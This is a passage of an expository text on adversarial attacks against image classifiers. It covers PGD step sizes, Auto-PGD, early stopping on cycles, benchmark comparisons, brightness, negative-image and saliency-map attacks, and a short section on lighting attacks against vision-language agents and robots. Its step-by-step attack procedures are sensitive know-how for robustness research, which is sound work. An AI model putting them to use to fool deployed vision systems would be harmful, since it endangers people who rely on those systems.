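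Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using the Inception v3 network and budgets from 2 to 128 on the scale from 0 to 255. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget barely helped until it passed 32. The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48. Above that it stopped improving, while FGSM reduced accuracy to almost zero at 128. They explain that at such budgets FGSM destroys the content of the picture, so that people cannot recognise it either. Small steps therefore work better at the budgets where the attack is of interest. The targeted version of the iterative method fooled the network on most pictures even at fairly small budgets.

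### One pixel and three step sizes

A loss with a single pixel u shows why small steps can help. Let

L(u) = −(u − 0.6)²

so that the loss is highest at u = 0.6. (A real cross-entropy loss is never negative, but only the shape matters here.) The pixel starts at 0.5 and the budget is 0.2, so it may take any value from 0.3 to 0.7. The gradient is −2(u − 0.6), which is positive below 0.6 and negative above it.

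| Step size | Values of u | Highest loss reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, … | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, … | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.5, 0.58, 0.66, 0.58, … | −0.0004 |

The loss at the start is −0.01. One full step of 0.2 overshoots the peak and lands at 0.7, where the loss is again −0.01, so FGSM gains nothing. A second full step returns the pixel to 0.5. With steps of 0.05, the pixel lands exactly on the peak and stops there because the gradient is zero. With steps of 0.08, the pixel gets close to the peak on the first move and then alternates between 0.58 and 0.66 forever.

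An attack that takes steps of 0.08 and returns its last image gives a pixel value of 0.58 after an odd number of steps and 0.66 after an even number. The loss at 0.66 is −0.0036, which is nine times as far below the peak as the loss at 0.58. Once the pixel has crossed the peak, it alternates between two points α apart, and the nearer one can be up to α/2 from the peak. Taking more steps therefore cannot improve on 0.58, but using a smaller step can.

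Small steps help here because the gradient changes sign inside the allowed range. If the peak were at 0.8, all three step sizes would take the pixel to its limit of 0.7 and hold it there, and FGSM would need the least computation. In a real network, the gradient at one pixel depends on all the others, so a pixel's best value changes while the attack runs. Recomputing the gradient after each small step lets the attack follow that value.

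### How far the steps can travel

N steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Nα. If the attack starts from the original picture, Nα must be at least ε for a pixel to reach its limit. A random start may place the pixel at one end of its allowed range when the loss is highest at the other end, and the pixel then has to move 2ε.

Published settings differ widely. The table gives values for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 on a 0 to 255 scale and for MNIST on a 0 to 1 scale.

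| Experiment | ε | α | Steps | Nα | Nα / ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, in training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, in testing | 8 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 5 |

Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which they chose so that the image could just reach the edge of the budget with a reasonable amount of computation. Since they start from the original picture, a pixel can reach the edge in that many steps if its gradient keeps the same sign nearly all the way.

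The MNIST attack starts from a random point and can change a pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 in its 40 steps, but the worst start requires a change of 0.6. For a mid-grey pixel, the distance from a random start to a given limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.6, so 40 steps are too few in a third of cases. But most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, and clipping leaves them a range only 0.3 wide, which 40 steps can always cover. Only pixels with an original brightness between 0.1 and 0.9 can start more than 0.4 from the limit they need to reach, and few MNIST pixels are in that range.

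CIFAR-10 photographs contain many more intermediate pixel values, so clipping helps less. Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel by at most 14, but a pixel that starts at one limit must move 16 to reach the other. With a random start, a pixel has a one in eight chance of being too far from a given limit to reach it. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD images was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. The 20-step attack could move pixels further and had more chances to correct its direction, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

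### A hundred thousand random starts

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, where no small change raises the loss further. An attack may stop at a low maximum when a much higher one exists within the budget. Mądry and colleagues looked for such cases by running PGD from 100,000 random starts per image, on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They tested both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on PGD images.

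The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, but the runs ended at different points. These end points were about as far apart as two random points within the budget, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original picture, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

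From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD. A network that resists PGD should then resist every such "first-order" attack. They compared this to cryptography, where security is guaranteed only against attackers with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist, but thought these would be hard to find with gradient methods.

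The experiment used many starts, but the space is very large. If 3 starts in 100,000 would lead to a better maximum, an experiment of this size has about a 5% chance of missing it. The experiment is therefore good evidence, for those images, against better maxima that PGD reaches more often than that, but it could easily miss rarer ones. For example, if PGD found a better maximum only when each of 20 particular pixels started in the correct half of its range, about one start in a million would succeed, and 100,000 starts would miss the maximum about nine times in ten.

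Every run used the same update rule and cross-entropy loss. The final losses were close together, so the starting point made little difference to them, but the runs did not test another rule or loss. A small difference in loss can still decide whether a label flips. On MNIST, using 20 restarts instead of one lowered the trained network's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

### Halving the step when progress stalls

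Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found three weaknesses in PGD with a fixed step size. The best step size varies between networks, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. The method doesn't adjust to the number of steps available, so the loss usually levels off early and the remaining steps are wasted. It also doesn't adjust to whether the loss is rising.

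Their replacement, Auto-PGD, leaves only the number of steps for the user to choose.

1. Begin with a step size of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.
2. Make a PGD step, including the projection. Then move by 0.75 times that step plus 0.25 times the previous move, and project again. The second term, called momentum, keeps the image from reversing direction too abruptly.
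3. Keep a record of the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size stayed the same there.
5. After halving, continue from the best image found so far.

The checkpoints become more frequent as the attack proceeds. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack searches widely with large steps early in the run, then refines the best result. If every checkpoint up to step 93 triggers a halving, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64.

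The one-pixel loss shows the effect if we leave out momentum. The first step size is 0.4, and the pixel jumps between its limits of 0.7 and 0.3. Only half of these jumps raise the loss, so the step size drops to 0.2. The pixel then alternates between 0.7 and 0.5, which have the same loss, so the step size drops to 0.1. The next step lands on 0.6.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The fixed-step attacks used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and ran for the same number of steps as Auto-PGD. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks. Averaged over all the networks, it lowered accuracy slightly further, to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that most often did best.

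Changing the loss made a larger difference. When a network is very confident, the cross-entropy gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel does not move. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_true − z_other) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_true is the logit of the true class, z_other is the largest logit among the other classes, and z_first and z_third are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes neither the predicted label nor the DLR, but it shrinks the combined probability of the wrong classes to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero.

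Switching from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered average accuracy under Auto-PGD by more than five points, to 48.53%. The same switch lowered average accuracy under the fixed-step attack from 54.84% to 50.47%, about five times the drop from replacing that attack with Auto-PGD while keeping cross-entropy. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 79.7% with cross-entropy and 44.5% with DLR, although the DLR attack also had five starts instead of one.

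These experiments also test the conjecture about first-order attacks. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at any of seven fixed step sizes, even when the fixed-step attack ran for 1,000 steps. The loss therefore levels off at a value that depends partly on the step rule. The conjecture can still hold if "PGD" covers every step rule, but then resisting one particular PGD attack doesn't guarantee much. Changing the loss is a bigger problem for such a guarantee, because an attacker with access to gradients can choose any loss.

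Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but not its gradients, found misclassified images within the budget that a gradient attack had missed. It reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The comparison was unequal, because Square Attack had 5,000 queries and Auto-PGD only 100 steps. On the same group's CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 44.8%, compared with 53.1% for Square Attack.

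PGD is a good default, as Mądry and colleagues argued, and the best alternatives often improve on it by only a point or two. But a network that withstands one PGD attack may still fail against others, including some that use only gradients. Croce and Hein therefore combined two forms of Auto-PGD with Square Attack and a method that looks for the smallest perturbation. The combination, AutoAttack, counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 defended networks had lower accuracy than their original publications had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points.

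### Stopping when the image repeats

Alternation like that between 0.58 and 0.66 also happens in real networks. PGD with a fixed step and no momentum computes each image from the current one alone, so if an image repeats, the attack will cycle forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, use this to end hopeless attacks early. Their version of PGD stops with a success when the label is wrong and with a failure when an image repeats. To save memory, it stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation instead of the full perturbation.

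Stopping when an image repeats cannot change the result, because the attack has already tried every image in the cycle and the classifier classified all of them correctly. This argument does not apply to Auto-PGD, where the next image also depends on the previous move and the current step size.

Doldo and colleagues found many cycles of two images and some of four or more, with the longer cycles occurring mainly on small photographs. All of these cycles lay on the boundary of the allowed set, unlike the one-pixel example, which cycles in the interior. An image is on the boundary if at least one pixel has changed by the full budget, so some pixels can still alternate within their ranges while others stay at their limits. Doldo and colleagues suggest that the attack often moves toward a maximum just outside the budget and steps to either side of the closest allowed point.

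Tests of cycle detection covered 12 defended networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, with a step size of ε/4 and at most 1,000 steps per picture. Cycle detection left accuracy under attack unchanged on all 12 networks and reduced the number of steps by 1.7% to 96.4%. The reduction was over 95% on four networks and under 2% on two, because cycles rarely formed on those two within the step limit. Those two runs took slightly longer than ordinary PGD because of the extra checking.

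On 11 of the networks, half of PGD's successful attacks took at most three steps, and on the twelfth, half took at most two. Almost all of the computation in a long evaluation is therefore spent on pictures on which the attack fails. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in three popular software libraries does not check for success after each step, so it runs every step even on pictures that are misclassified early.

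The steps saved can be used for restarts. In a version with at most 500 steps, Doldo and colleagues moved to a new random start whenever they detected a cycle. Compared with stopping at the first cycle, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR networks, and two of the seven showed no drop. Restarts lowered accuracy by much more, 2.8 points, on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, though the attacks and networks differ in several other ways.

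Doldo and colleagues also claim that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD. In their tests it lowered accuracy more on five of the seven CIFAR networks, by 7 to 12 points on four of them. Their Auto-PGD results are doubtful, however. On one CIFAR-10 network they report 69.4% accuracy under Auto-PGD with five starts and 500 steps in total. Croce and Hein had reported 61.7% for the same network at the same budget, with a single start and 100 steps. A longer attack should not do so much worse, and the most likely cause is a difference in the software or its settings. Croce and Hein's figure would put Auto-PGD almost level with fixed-step PGD, which reduced that network's accuracy to 62.0%.

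### Comparisons at equal cost

Published comparisons of attacks often differ in the networks, software and amount of computation used. To remove these differences, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, most of them defended. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per picture. A typical PGD step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so this limit allows about 1,000 steps.

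An attack's score depends on how small a perturbation it needs. The best known result for each picture is the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. The score is based on two curves of accuracy against the perturbation budget, one for the attack and one for the best known results, and on how far each falls below the accuracy on clean pictures. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result on every picture.

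Suppose a classifier labels two pictures correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it have sizes 0.02 and 0.04. An attack that needs 0.03 and 0.04 scores 50%, because it removes half as much area from under the accuracy curve as the best known results do. The score is therefore quite sensitive to small differences in perturbation size. It also depends on which attacks are in the test, so adding a better attack could lower the other attacks' scores.

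PGD works at a fixed budget and does not look for the smallest perturbation. The experimenters therefore ran it at ten budgets per picture, first doubling or halving ε and then narrowing the interval. They divided the 2,000 passes among the ten runs, which left roughly 100 steps for each.

Under the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9%. In a run that processed one picture at a time, PGD scored 93.6%, the basic iterative method 95.1% and Auto-PGD 98.5%. Using many gradients instead of one therefore added about 30 points, and later improvements in step size and loss added another three to five. The gap between older and newer iterative methods was smaller on ImageNet, where a targeted form of Auto-PGD, which tries several wrong classes, led with 99.2% and the basic iterative method, from 2016, scored 98%.

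The basic iterative method did better than PGD on CIFAR-10, even though the two differ mainly in that PGD starts from a random point. Cinà and colleagues ran each attack with the default settings of its software library, and those settings may account for the difference.

No fixed-step attack ranked first under any norm. Cinà and colleagues conclude that shrinking the step during the attack leads to better results. The ranking supports this, but the leading attacks also differ from PGD in other ways, and the benchmark did not change one component at a time. The benchmark also helped the fixed-step attacks by keeping the best image found during a run, even when the attack itself would have returned the last one.

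Scores sometimes differed more between implementations of the same attack than between attacks. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library, which used the DLR loss by default, and 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, another library's version scored 77.5%, compared with 97.5% for the original. That version used five random starts at each perturbation budget instead of one, which used up the 2,000 passes before the search reached the smaller perturbations.

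## Attacks that change brightness

PGD uses the input gradient to choose a separate direction of change for each of the 784 pixels in a digit image. An attacker who changes brightness has far fewer choices and often needs no gradient. The simplest method makes the whole image lighter or darker. A brightness-selected attack alters only pixels of a certain brightness, such as those in a digit's strokes. The saliency-map attack does use gradients to pick a few influential pixels, which it turns fully white or black.

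| Attack | What the attacker chooses | What the attacker must know | Usual measure of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed brightness shift | One number, in advance | Nothing about the classifier | L-infinity |
| Searched shift or contrast change | One or two numbers, by trial | The label returned for each trial | The range of those numbers (L-infinity for a pure shift) |
| Brightness-selected attack | A brightness rule and a number of pixels | Nothing about the classifier | L0 |
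| Saliency-map attack | Which pixels to turn white or black | The architecture and parameters | L0 |

### Shifts and contrast changes

A brightness shift adds the same amount b to every pixel and clips the result:

x′ = clip(x + b, 0, 1)

A brightness change adds b to each pixel value x, so a positive b lightens the picture and a negative b darkens it. A contrast change multiplies each pixel value by 1 + c. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) combines the two as (1 + c)x + b. With c = −0.5 and b = 0.25, for example, black goes from 0 to 0.25, white goes from 1 to 0.75, and mid-grey stays at 0.5.

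On MNIST, multiplying the pixel values changes only the ink, because the black background stays at 0. Adding a positive amount turns the background grey but leaves fully inked pixels at 1, because clipping cancels the increase.

Sources differ on whether to call multiplying pixel values a contrast change or a brightness change. Li and colleagues and *VerifIoU* (2024) call it a contrast change, but Baidu (2019) calls it a brightness change in the code of its Perceptron robustness benchmark. The formula is therefore a better guide than the name, though it sometimes needs checking too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a formula that adds b to each pixel, with b drawn between 0.3 and 1.7. That range makes sense only for a multiplier, since adding 0.3 or more could never darken a picture.

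To turn a shift into an attack, the attacker increases it until the label changes:

1. Start from a picture that the classifier labels correctly, with b = 0.
2. Increase b by a small amount.
3. Apply the shift to the original picture, clip it and submit the result.
4. Stop if the label is wrong or b has reached its limit. Otherwise return to step 2.
5. Repeat the search with negative values of b, and keep the smaller of the two successful shifts.

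This attack needs queries but no scores or gradients. Baidu's code does the same by multiplying pixel values. By default it tries up to 500 factors between 1 and 255 and up to 500 between 1 and 1/255, stopping in each direction at the first wrong label. The factors are evenly spaced in each direction, so the first darkening factor is 0.998 but the first brightening factor is about 1.51. If the classifier mislabels a picture only at a factor of 1.2, the search misses the error. At the largest factor, every pixel in an 8-bit picture turns white unless it is completely black.

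A white-box attacker can adjust the brightness shift b using the gradient of the loss with respect to b. Raising b raises every pixel equally, so, ignoring clipping, this gradient is the sum of the entries of the input gradient. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) uses gradient updates of this kind for both brightness and contrast.

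### A shift against a sign step

A linear classifier shows what the attacker loses by moving all pixels together. Its score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ plus a bias. A shift of b changes the score by

b(w₁ + … + wₙ)

while a sign step of size ε lowers it by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Positive and negative weights cancel in the sum of the weights but not in the sum of their absolute values. Without clipping, a brightness shift therefore never changes the score more than a sign step of the same L-infinity size, and it changes the score equally only if no two weights have opposite signs. In the earlier four-pixel example, the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 add up to zero, so an unclipped shift of any size would leave the score at 0.13, although a sign step of 0.1 flipped the label.

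If the second weight is 0.3 instead and the bias is −0.02, the picture (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6) still scores 0.13, but the weights add up to 0.6. The formula predicts that dimming will flip the label at 0.13/0.6, or about 0.22. Clipping changes this amount, because a pixel at 0 cannot get darker.

| Dimming | Pixels after clipping | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | (0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.01 |
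| 0.3 | (0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3) | 0 |
| 0.4 | (0, 0.3, 0, 0.2) | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.2, 0, 0.1) | 0 |
| 0.6 | (0, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.02 |

The first pixel, which has the largest weight, reaches black at a dimming of 0.2. The other three weights add up to only 0.1, so removing the remaining 0.01 of the score takes another 0.1 of dimming, and the label flips just past 0.3. At 0.4 the third pixel is black too. The weights of the two pixels that are not yet black add up to −0.1, so further dimming raises the score. The label is correct again between 0.5 and about 0.63, then wrong until the picture is entirely black.

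A sign step of 0.1 gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7), with a score of −0.01. Its L-infinity size is about a third of the shift's. For a linear score, a shift can never do better than a sign step of the same L-infinity size, even after clipping, because the clipped sign step is the best perturbation within that limit. In a deep network, a shift may occasionally do better than FGSM, whose single step can overshoot, but it still cannot do better than the best perturbation within the same limit.

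Uniform shifts are also large in the L2 norm. A shift of 0.3 on all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 before clipping, nearly twice what Tanay and Griffin needed against their linear classifier of 3s and 7s. Clipping can shorten the shift. If a digit has 150 inked pixels on a black background, darkening it by 0.3 changes only the inked pixels, so the length is at most 3.7.

*DeepXplore* (2017) describes a testing program that starts with an image several networks classify the same way and uses gradients to search for an altered version on which they disagree. In its lighting mode, each step changes all pixels by the same amount, and the mean of the gradient entries determines the direction. This is the best direction for a small shift because the mean has the same sign as the sum. The gradient comes from an objective that rewards both disagreement and activating neurons that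 earlier tests left inactive.

The experimenters started from 2,000 MNIST digits for each of three small convolutional networks, which scan the picture with small filters. They found 1,073 disagreements when testing LeNet-1, 1,968 for LeNet-4 and 827 for LeNet-5. These counts show that lighting changes can easily make networks with similar accuracy disagree. They don't measure how large a shift each network can withstand, since the search had no stated limit on the shift and a very light or dark digit may be hard for anyone to read.

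### The worst brightness and a random one

A worst-case search checks whether any brightness in a given range makes the classifier fail, while an average-case test draws a random brightness for each picture and counts the errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses random draws. Fixed tests, such as the brightness test in a corrupted version of MNIST, don't search for the worst value either.

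The four-pixel picture gives different results under the two tests. If the dimming is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.7, the classifier labels the picture correctly about 62% of the time. A worst-case search over the same range counts the picture as misclassified. But the search has to try enough values, since one that tried only 0.2 and 0.6 would find no error.

The smallest successful change found by an evenly spaced search is an upper limit on the smallest change that could succeed. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) pairs such a search with a verifier, a program that proves that no change below some size can flip the label. The true minimum lies between these two sizes. The paper also found that verifiers give very poor results if they first convert the brightness range into a separate range for each pixel. That conversion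 lets pixels move in opposite directions, so the verifier must rule out sign steps as well as shifts.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) avoids the conversion by giving the network one extra input and adding that input's value to every pixel. The verifier can then limit this value to between −β and β. It can also allow each pixel a separate change of up to ε, which covers a brightness shift and small noise at once.

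Li and colleagues compared random changes with stronger searches, including a form of PGD, on 500 test pictures from each of three datasets. The networks had ordinary training. The values of b and c ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 on MNIST and from −0.4 to 0.4 on the photographs. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly.

| Dataset | Clean | Brightness, random | Brightness, search | Brightness and contrast, random | Brightness and contrast, search |
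|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 44.4 | 42.6 | 21.0 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet | 74.4 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Searching gained at most 1.8 points over random changes when the attacker chose one number, but 11.4 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker chose two. A random test is therefore a fair substitute for a search over brightness alone, at least on these networks, but it becomes less reliable as the attacker chooses more numbers.

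The MNIST network's accuracy barely fell under a brightness shift of 0.5, even though that is twice the perturbation limit in the 2014 FGSM tests. Apart from clipping, a shift preserves the difference between ink and background that defines a digit. The photograph classifiers failed at a smaller shift, so good results on MNIST are weak evidence of how classifiers handle brightness changes in photographs.

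Li and colleagues also built a defence with guarantees. They trained networks on randomly altered pictures, then had each network classify many random variations of a test picture and return the most frequent label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, they can calculate, with 99.9% confidence, a range of brightness changes that cannot alter the result. For brightness changes alone, the method certified correct labels for 98.2% of the MNIST pictures, 87.0% of the CIFAR-10 ones and 70.0% of the ImageNet ones.

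The guarantee is possible partly because the attacker controls one number instead of hundreds. The proof also requires that two successive changes equal a single change of the same kind. The formula (1 + c)x + b has this property, but it no longer holds when pixel values are clipped. For example, lightening a pixel from 0.8 by 0.5, clipping it to 1 and then darkening it by 0.5 gives 0.5, whereas a single change equal to the sum of the two shifts, which is zero, would leave it at 0.8. The guarantee therefore covers the formula without clipping, and images with clipped pixels would need a further argument.

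### Negative images

A photographic negative replaces every pixel x by 1 − x. In the combined formula, this is a contrast change with c = −2 and a shift of b = 1. The attacker needs no access to the classifier. On a purely black and white digit, the perturbation is as large as it can be, with an L-infinity norm of 1, an L2 length of 28 and an L0 norm of 784. The negative arguably still counts as an attack because people can recognise the object.

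Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained a LeNet-5 network on MNIST digits. It correctly classified 99.21% of ordinary test digits but only 34.65% of their negatives. Its wrong predictions tended to be 4 or 6. When they added shifted and mirrored copies of the digits to the training data, accuracy hardly changed on ordinary digits but fell to 12.38% on negatives. They repeated this experiment several times with similar results.

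Ten people took part in a test of whether negatives remain recognisable, which used traffic signs instead of digits. They matched each sign to a set of reference pictures, without knowing that the test included negatives, and were right on 98.48% of ordinary colour signs and 97.31% of their negatives. A network with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary signs, 98.54%, classified only 12.66% of negatives correctly. The result supports the claim that people can still recognise negatives of signs, where shape often identifies the class, and it is likely to hold for digits too.

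A follow-up study, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), found that three kinds of MNIST classifier did badly on negatives. Accuracy was 0% for a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, about 8% for fully connected networks and 28.3% for a convolutional network. The convolutional network's accuracy was 12.2% without batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the values inside a network on a standard scale during training.

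When Hosseini and colleagues trained the softmax classifier on both pictures and their negatives, it reached only about 15% accuracy on its own training data. This is partly because the classifier is linear. In a linear classifier, the score for one class minus the score for another, say 3 minus 7, has the same total across a picture and its negative for every picture. If that total is positive, any picture that scores higher for 7 than for 3 must have a negative that scores higher for 3. So at most one of the ten classes can have both a picture and its negative labelled correctly. If the classes are equally common, accuracy on originals and negatives together cannot exceed 55%, however long the classifier is trained.

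Deeper networks do not have this limit. After training on both ordinary images and negatives, the convolutional network classified about 99.5% of each correctly. When its training included negatives of only nine digits, it still recognised 97.7% of the negatives of the tenth. Without batch normalisation it recognised none of them, and neither did the fully connected networks. The original failure thus reflects training data in which the ink was always bright. A defender who expects negatives can largely remove the problem by training on them, but ordinary test accuracy does not show that the problem exists.

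### Lighting attacks since 2025

Recent attacks model light falling on a scene instead of shifting brightness uniformly. They mostly target vision-language systems, and the attacker searches over a few properties of the light.

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) attacks agents that follow written directions through indoor scenes. In one version, the light level stays constant, and the attacker finds a damaging level by comparing two candidates in each round. This is a black-box search over intensity, like the search over b, but the feedback comes from the agent's performance on its task. In the other version, lights go on or off when the agent must make an important decision.

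*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) uses triangular patches of light. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best candidate patches to lower the probability of the true label and spread the remaining probability over many labels. In *Light as Deception* (2025), ChatGPT proposes the initial colours and direction of the light, and an image model relights the picture. Further optimisation moves the attacked model's internal representation of the picture away from the correct text while keeping it close to that of the original picture.

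*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes an attack that shines a spotlight on a robot's workspace. The attacker chooses the light's height, spread, intensity and colour, but cannot change them once the robot starts work. The same light must therefore work across many tasks, whereas a digital attacker can choose a new shift for each picture.

These attacks are more flexible than a uniform shift, because one light can affect different parts of a scene differently and change their colour. A per-pixel norm is a poor measure of whether such a light would look normal in a room. The results of these attacks also can't be compared directly with MNIST results, because the targets include agents that act over many steps.

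### Pixels selected by their brightness

An attacker can use brightness to choose where to make changes. In a digit, bright pixels are mostly strokes, dark pixels are mostly background, and an edge lies where the two meet. A simple attack takes four steps:

1. Mark all pixels that satisfy a brightness rule, such as x > 0.5.
2. Choose k of the marked pixels.
3. Darken them if they are bright, or lighten them if they are dark.
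4. Submit the picture.

The number k is an L0 limit, while an individual pixel may change by the full range.

Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, tested three such rules on MNIST. On a scale from 0 to 1, they are:

- **Foreground:** replace a random pixel brighter than 0 by (1 − x)/2.
- **Background:** replace a random pixel darker than about 0.39 by 1 − x/2.
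- **Edge:** choose a random pixel that has a neighbour on the other side of mid-grey, then darken it if it is bright and lighten it if it is dark.

The foreground formula turns fully inked pixels black, but it lightens any pixel with a value below one third, so a pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.45. Cheng and Hu first selected only pixels above about 0.39, which left a grey outline of the digit after 20 or more changes. Selecting every pixel above 0 also changes the faint pixels in that outline, but the formula turns the faintest ones mid-grey instead of black.

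They enlarged each digit to 56 by 56 pixels and made each change cover a 2 by 2 square, equivalent to one pixel of the original. In the largest test they made 200 changes, enough to alter about a quarter of the picture. They averaged the results over repeated runs with random selections. The table gives the percentage of test digits classified correctly after 40 and 200 changes.

| Network | Clean | Foreground, 40 / 200 | Background, 40 / 200 | Edge, 40 / 200 |
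|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.2 | 87.9 / 44.7 | 81.6 / 51.3 | 82.3 / 39.7 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 99.3 | 93.2 / 48.9 | 94.3 / 55.9 | 87.4 / 56.3 |
| VGG-19 | 99.3 | 97.4 / 74.8 | 94.5 / 62.1 | 93.0 / 73.2 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 98.7 | 92.1 / 53.1 | 86.0 / 13.3 | 82.6 / 48.5 |
| Fully connected | 97.1 | 87.4 / 40.6 | 89.1 / 39.6 | 91.9 / 60.9 |

The most damaging rule varied by network. After 200 changes, it was edge noise for ResNet-50, foreground noise for ResNet-50V2 and background noise for the other three. Cheng and Hu suggest that skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, make networks less robust. VGG-19 has no skip connections and did best overall. However, the fully connected network also has none, and it did worse than ResNet-50V2, which has them, after 200 foreground or background changes. Five networks that differ in many other ways are too few to isolate the cause.

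These figures show typical damage because the pixels were selected at random. An attacker who chose the same number of pixels more carefully would do more damage. Cheng and Hu cite a result in which DeepFool left another MNIST network with 13% accuracy. DeepFool is a white-box attack that moves a picture towards the nearest class boundary and usually changes at least 200 pixels. ResNet-50 was still 40% to 51% accurate after changes to 200 random pixels. The comparison is rough because the networks and the sizes of the changes to individual pixels differ.

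### The saliency-map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used gradients to choose which pixels to alter. Their attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters but does not need the training data. The attack is targeted, and it limits how many pixels change but allows each one to change from black to white.

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss. The saliency-map attack instead computes how each of the classifier's outputs changes with each pixel. For a target class t and a pixel i, let aᵢ be the rate at which the output for t rises as the pixel gets brighter, and let oᵢ be the sum of the corresponding rates for all other classes. For brightening, the saliency of the pixel is

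S(i) = aᵢ · |oᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and oᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

A high value means that brightening the pixel raises the target and lowers its competitors. For darkening, both signs reverse:

S(i) = |aᵢ| · oᵢ if aᵢ ≤ 0 and oᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues search over pairs. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and o = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and o = −6. Each has a saliency of 0 on its own. Together they have a = 4.5 and o = −5.9, which gives the pair a saliency of 26.55. The full attack by brightening works as follows:

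1. Compute the rates for all 784 pixels and ten classes at the current picture.
2. Add up a and o for each available pair of pixels, and discard pairs unless a is positive and o is negative.
3. Turn both pixels of the pair with the highest saliency fully white.
4. Remove those pixels from the available set.
5. Stop if the classifier returns the target class or the pixel limit leaves no room for another pair. Otherwise return to step 1.

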